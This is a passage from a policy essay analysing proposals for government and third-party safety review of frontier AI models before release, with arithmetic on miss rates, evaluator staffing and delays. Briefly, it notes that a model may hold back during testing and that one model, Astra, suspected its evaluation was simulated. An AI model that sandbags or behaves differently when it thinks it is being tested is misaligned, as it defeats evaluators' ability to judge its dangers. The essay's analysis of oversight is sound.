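If models with unfinished checks had to wait instead, the overall miss rate would return to 10%, but safe models would be delayed too, and the agency would have less reason to hurry. Anthropic's framework is closer to this approach, since an agency could treat giving the evaluator too little time as a violation. Apollo's three days with Astra might have raised the question of whether such a violation had occurred.

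A better default would be limited release. When time ran out, the company could offer the model to vetted users, with strong safeguards, while the review continued. If these limits prevented 80% of the harm from an unchecked dangerous model, the expected harm would match an overall miss rate of 14%, compared with 46% under full release. The review would still need a final deadline, or the agency could leave a model in limited release for years.

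### Staff, clearances and secret tests

Khan (2026) similarly argues in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a detailed critique of OpenAI's blueprint, that CAISI would need enough people and tools to keep up with every frontier release before its evaluation had real force. OpenAI acknowledges this and would introduce the requirement only once CAISI was ready. The company wants Congress to fund CAISI permanently, let it hire quickly at competitive pay and give it access to classified computers.

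Releases also tend to come in bursts. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Suppose the four arrived at even intervals and each needed an NSA review that took one team 30 days. A single team reviewing them in order would finish only the first two within 60 days of their arrival. Two teams could finish all four in that time, though the second might have little to do in a quiet month. An agency that staffs for the average number of releases will miss deadlines whenever several companies release models together.

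The definition of a substantial change also matters. If every update needs a new review, the queue grows and companies may save up improvements for fewer, larger releases. OpenAI fears this outcome because it prefers to release models in small steps and learn from each one. But if the threshold for review is too high, a dangerous change may escape review because the company considers it minor, as Boeing did with its flight-control software.

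The executive order also makes the benchmarking process classified, so a developer cannot easily train a model on the test questions. NSA staff can also draw on intelligence about attackers that no company has. For both reasons, their mistakes should be less correlated with the developer's.

But secrecy also prevents outside researchers from finding faults in the tests. A company that disagrees with a result may struggle to challenge it, and only people with security clearances can do the testing. The order lets officials share assessments with developers where appropriate. Sharing them would help companies fix problems, but if the assessments revealed too much about the tests, the next model might do well because its developer knew what to expect.

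Gottheimer argues that outside testing organisations can help developers but lack the capacity and clearances to replace government reviews. New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public* reports that his bill would give the NSA full access to each model. He's probably right that outsiders cannot replace the NSA on classified matters, but they could share the work. If half of each review needed no classified information, licensed evaluators could do that half, and the cleared staff who now complete six reviews could contribute to twelve. All ten models in the earlier example would then get a review in time. If the outsiders were as good as the government's testers, the overall miss rate would fall from 46% to 10%.

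More staff would not be enough to check for some dangers. Khan notes that there is no agreed way to measure loss of control or progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. OpenAI suggests that CAISI develop the methods with help from AI companies and others. Excluding the companies would be foolish because they know the most about their models, but tests they help design may miss the same risks that they overlook.

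### Who chooses the evaluator

Anthropic proposes requiring companies to use at least one qualified evaluator with no financial interest in them. The evaluator would see an unredacted risk report, test the company's most capable models and publish a review, including any disagreement with the company's conclusions. The company would still choose its evaluator, and Anthropic warns that companies may look for the most lenient one.

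If a company could privately approach three evaluators, each with a 10% miss rate and independent errors, 27% of dangerous models would pass at least one evaluation. Random assignment to a single evaluator would reduce this to 10%. Anthropic suggests random assignment from a list of highly rated evaluators, particularly when the stakes are high. It also suggests funding evaluators with government money or a common industry fund, so that they do not depend on one customer.

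Private certification bodies raise the same issue. The June discussion draft of the Great American AI Act defines "independent verification organization" (Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*). Khan argues that with only about five frontier companies to check, government evaluators might be faster and more independent than a new private industry.

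Government evaluators could still face political pressure, as some nuclear regulators have. Anthropic's framework would require the agency to treat models with equivalent abilities alike, and would let companies challenge its decisions in court. These provisions would make favouritism harder, but would do less to prevent a government from being lenient towards every company.

The shortage of specialists also threatens independence. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on state AI laws by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, discloses that one of its authors has since moved to Anthropic, one adviser to OpenAI and another author to a California state agency. This does not mean their advice was biased, but people who hope to work for a company may be reluctant to offend it. Anthropic suggests that evaluators might have to wait before taking such a job. That would reduce the conflict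 but might discourage some good candidates from becoming evaluators.

### A wait before a model helps build its successor

Most of the proposed checks concern release, but a company can use a dangerous model internally long before then. Amodei would therefore require risk assessments before internal training and use. He also suggested that Congress make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help develop later ones. The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) reports that the delay would give researchers time for safety tests and better security. Freedom Bunker adds that a qualified agency could extend the wait. Anthropic has chosen 14 days for its own models, with an exception for safety work.

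The wait would usually delay the next model by less than its full length, because the company could keep working with the old one. If the new model makes research *s* times as fast and the wait lasts *w* days, the delay is

*w*(1 − 1/*s*)

as long as the old model could not finish the work during the wait. If the new model doubles the speed of research, a 60-day wait delays its successor by 30 days. A project that would have taken 180 days takes 210, which is only 17% longer. If the new model makes research ten times as fast and would finish the project in 18 days, the same wait stretches it to 72 days, four times as long.

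This supports Amodei's comparison of the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, since the wait has the greatest effect when AI development is accelerating fastest. It also supports part of the objection from Andrew Yoon, head of research at the safety group CivAI, who called the proposed waits "too fast" and said that progress could still speed up dramatically. In the ten-times example, the company would still take only 72 days to produce a successor that would have taken 180 days with the old model. A fixed wait sets a minimum length for each generation, but doesn't limit how much more capable each model is than the last.

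### State laws and the European Union

States have mostly required companies to explain and document their safety work without giving officials a veto over releases. Under California's SB 53, from 2025, companies design their own safety practices and disclose evidence about them, and government bodies verify their claims. New York has passed a similar law, and Illinois's SB 315 adds outside audits. An audit can reveal that a company is not following its own rules, but it can block a release only if the release depends on the result.

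Two other Californian bills dealt with those who check AI models. A 2025 version of SB 813 would have let the state's attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models, and would have given developers of certified models a defence against some lawsuits. That defence would have given developers a reason to choose a lenient certifier. A 2025 version of AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with the state and given the public a way to report misconduct by them.

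In November, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues recommended that California strengthen its system for evaluating AI, make sure the government learns enough about serious incidents, and prepare for recursive self-improvement. They see the state as a source of evidence for later federal laws.

OpenAI wants one national system to replace state laws on the same risks. In *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, it argues that no state can fully match the federal government's expertise, resources and access. This is a good argument for federal testing, but not for cancelling state laws before that testing works. Khan warns that Congress could cancel them too early, because it can override a law immediately but will need years to build an evaluation system. Anthropic's framework would keep state laws unless Congress enacted a system at least as strong as the framework's toughest measures,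 although Anthropic's draft bill would override some state laws.

The European Union doesn't require approval before release either, but the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose AI model afterwards and ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall it. A provider that does not comply risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Such powers help only if officials know that something has gone wrong. Providers of the most advanced models must report serious incidents, but OpenAI did not report one from May 2026 involving RubyGems, a software distribution service. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* suggests that uncertainty about what the law covers may partly explain why.

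### The case against prior approval

In June, Amodei compared advanced AI models to aircraft, cars and drugs, and argued that the models should have to pass technical tests like those the FAA requires. Opponents of licensing have several good reasons to doubt that requiring such tests would work as well for AI.

Delay could harm defenders. The models that help attackers break into systems also help people repair them, and Anthropic's partners used Mythos to find a great many flaws. A 60-day review would leave some of those flaws open for longer. The executive order does not fully avoid this problem, since its 30 days come before trusted partners get the model. Letting a small group of defenders use the model during the review would prevent much of the harm, though one of them might misuse it or let someone steal it.

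Delay may also help foreign competitors. Freedom Bunker quotes Amodei as saying that American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A 60-day review would use up between a sixth and a third of that lead in released products. But if companies kept developing new models during each review, every release would come 60 days later, so the lead would shrink only once. The wait before self-improvement, however, would slow each generation in turn. To protect the lead, Amodei proposes combining the domestic rules with tighter controls on exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

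Another objection is that licensing favours large companies. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, argued that Amodei's plan would let established firms write the rules and shut out competitors. Anthropic's framework is meant to protect small firms. It would cover the developer of a very large model only if the company's annual AI revenue exceeded $500 million or its annual spending on AI research exceeded $1 billion.

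But a growing company would eventually reach the threshold, where Khan says such requirements can act as a tollbooth. A $5 million review would equal 1% of annual revenue for a company earning $500 million but 0.01% for one earning $50 billion. Public funding could reduce this disadvantage for smaller companies. Raising the threshold would also help, but it would leave a larger number of dangerous models unchecked, since a small company could still build one.

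The objection about immature tests is harder to answer. If 5 of every 100 models were dangerous, and a test missed 10% of them and wrongly flagged 20% of the safe ones, it would flag 4.5 dangerous models and 19 safe ones on average. Refusing all of them would block about four safe models for each dangerous one. That might be worthwhile if the danger was a pandemic, but it would be a poor basis for permanent bans. If a flag led to another month of testing instead, the harm from wrongly flagging the 19 safe models would be much smaller.

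Immature tests are also more of a problem when a model passes than when it fails. If a model breaks into a well-protected system during a test, it clearly has that ability. If it doesn't, the testers may have used it badly or run out of time, or the model may have held back. Regulators therefore have a fairly strong basis for acting on demonstrated hacking skills, but a weaker one for calling a model safe. Loss of control is harder to judge either way, as AISI found when Astra suspected that its exercise was simulated.

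Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project criticise Amodei from the other side, on the grounds that the tests are immature. They argue that nobody can reliably predict a model's dangers, so case-by-case approval could let companies continue dangerous work with official backing. A regulator could reduce this risk by publishing what it tested, how long it had and what it could not rule out, instead of declaring the model safe. That would not satisfy those who want development to stop, because the company could still go ahead.

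### Prospects in Congress

By 1 December Congress had passed none of these bills and had several more to consider. The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary issue an emergency order to suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, even if the company used it only internally (Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026)). Representative Lori Trahan was reworking the bill so it would override only weaker state laws, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026).

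Three House members from both parties published an outline of another bill, the SAFE AI Act, on 19 November. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes outside checks, an emergency power to stop dangerous models and freedom for states to go further. In September, senators were also negotiating a bill that would let the federal government block models and let companies challenge those decisions in federal court. Stan reports that the main dispute was over who would run the tests (*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

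A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced AI development until federal rules are in place.

Democrats will control both chambers from January, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. But Trump has warned that strict rules could slow American progress in AI. Overriding a veto would take up to 31 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate, even if every Democrat voted to override.
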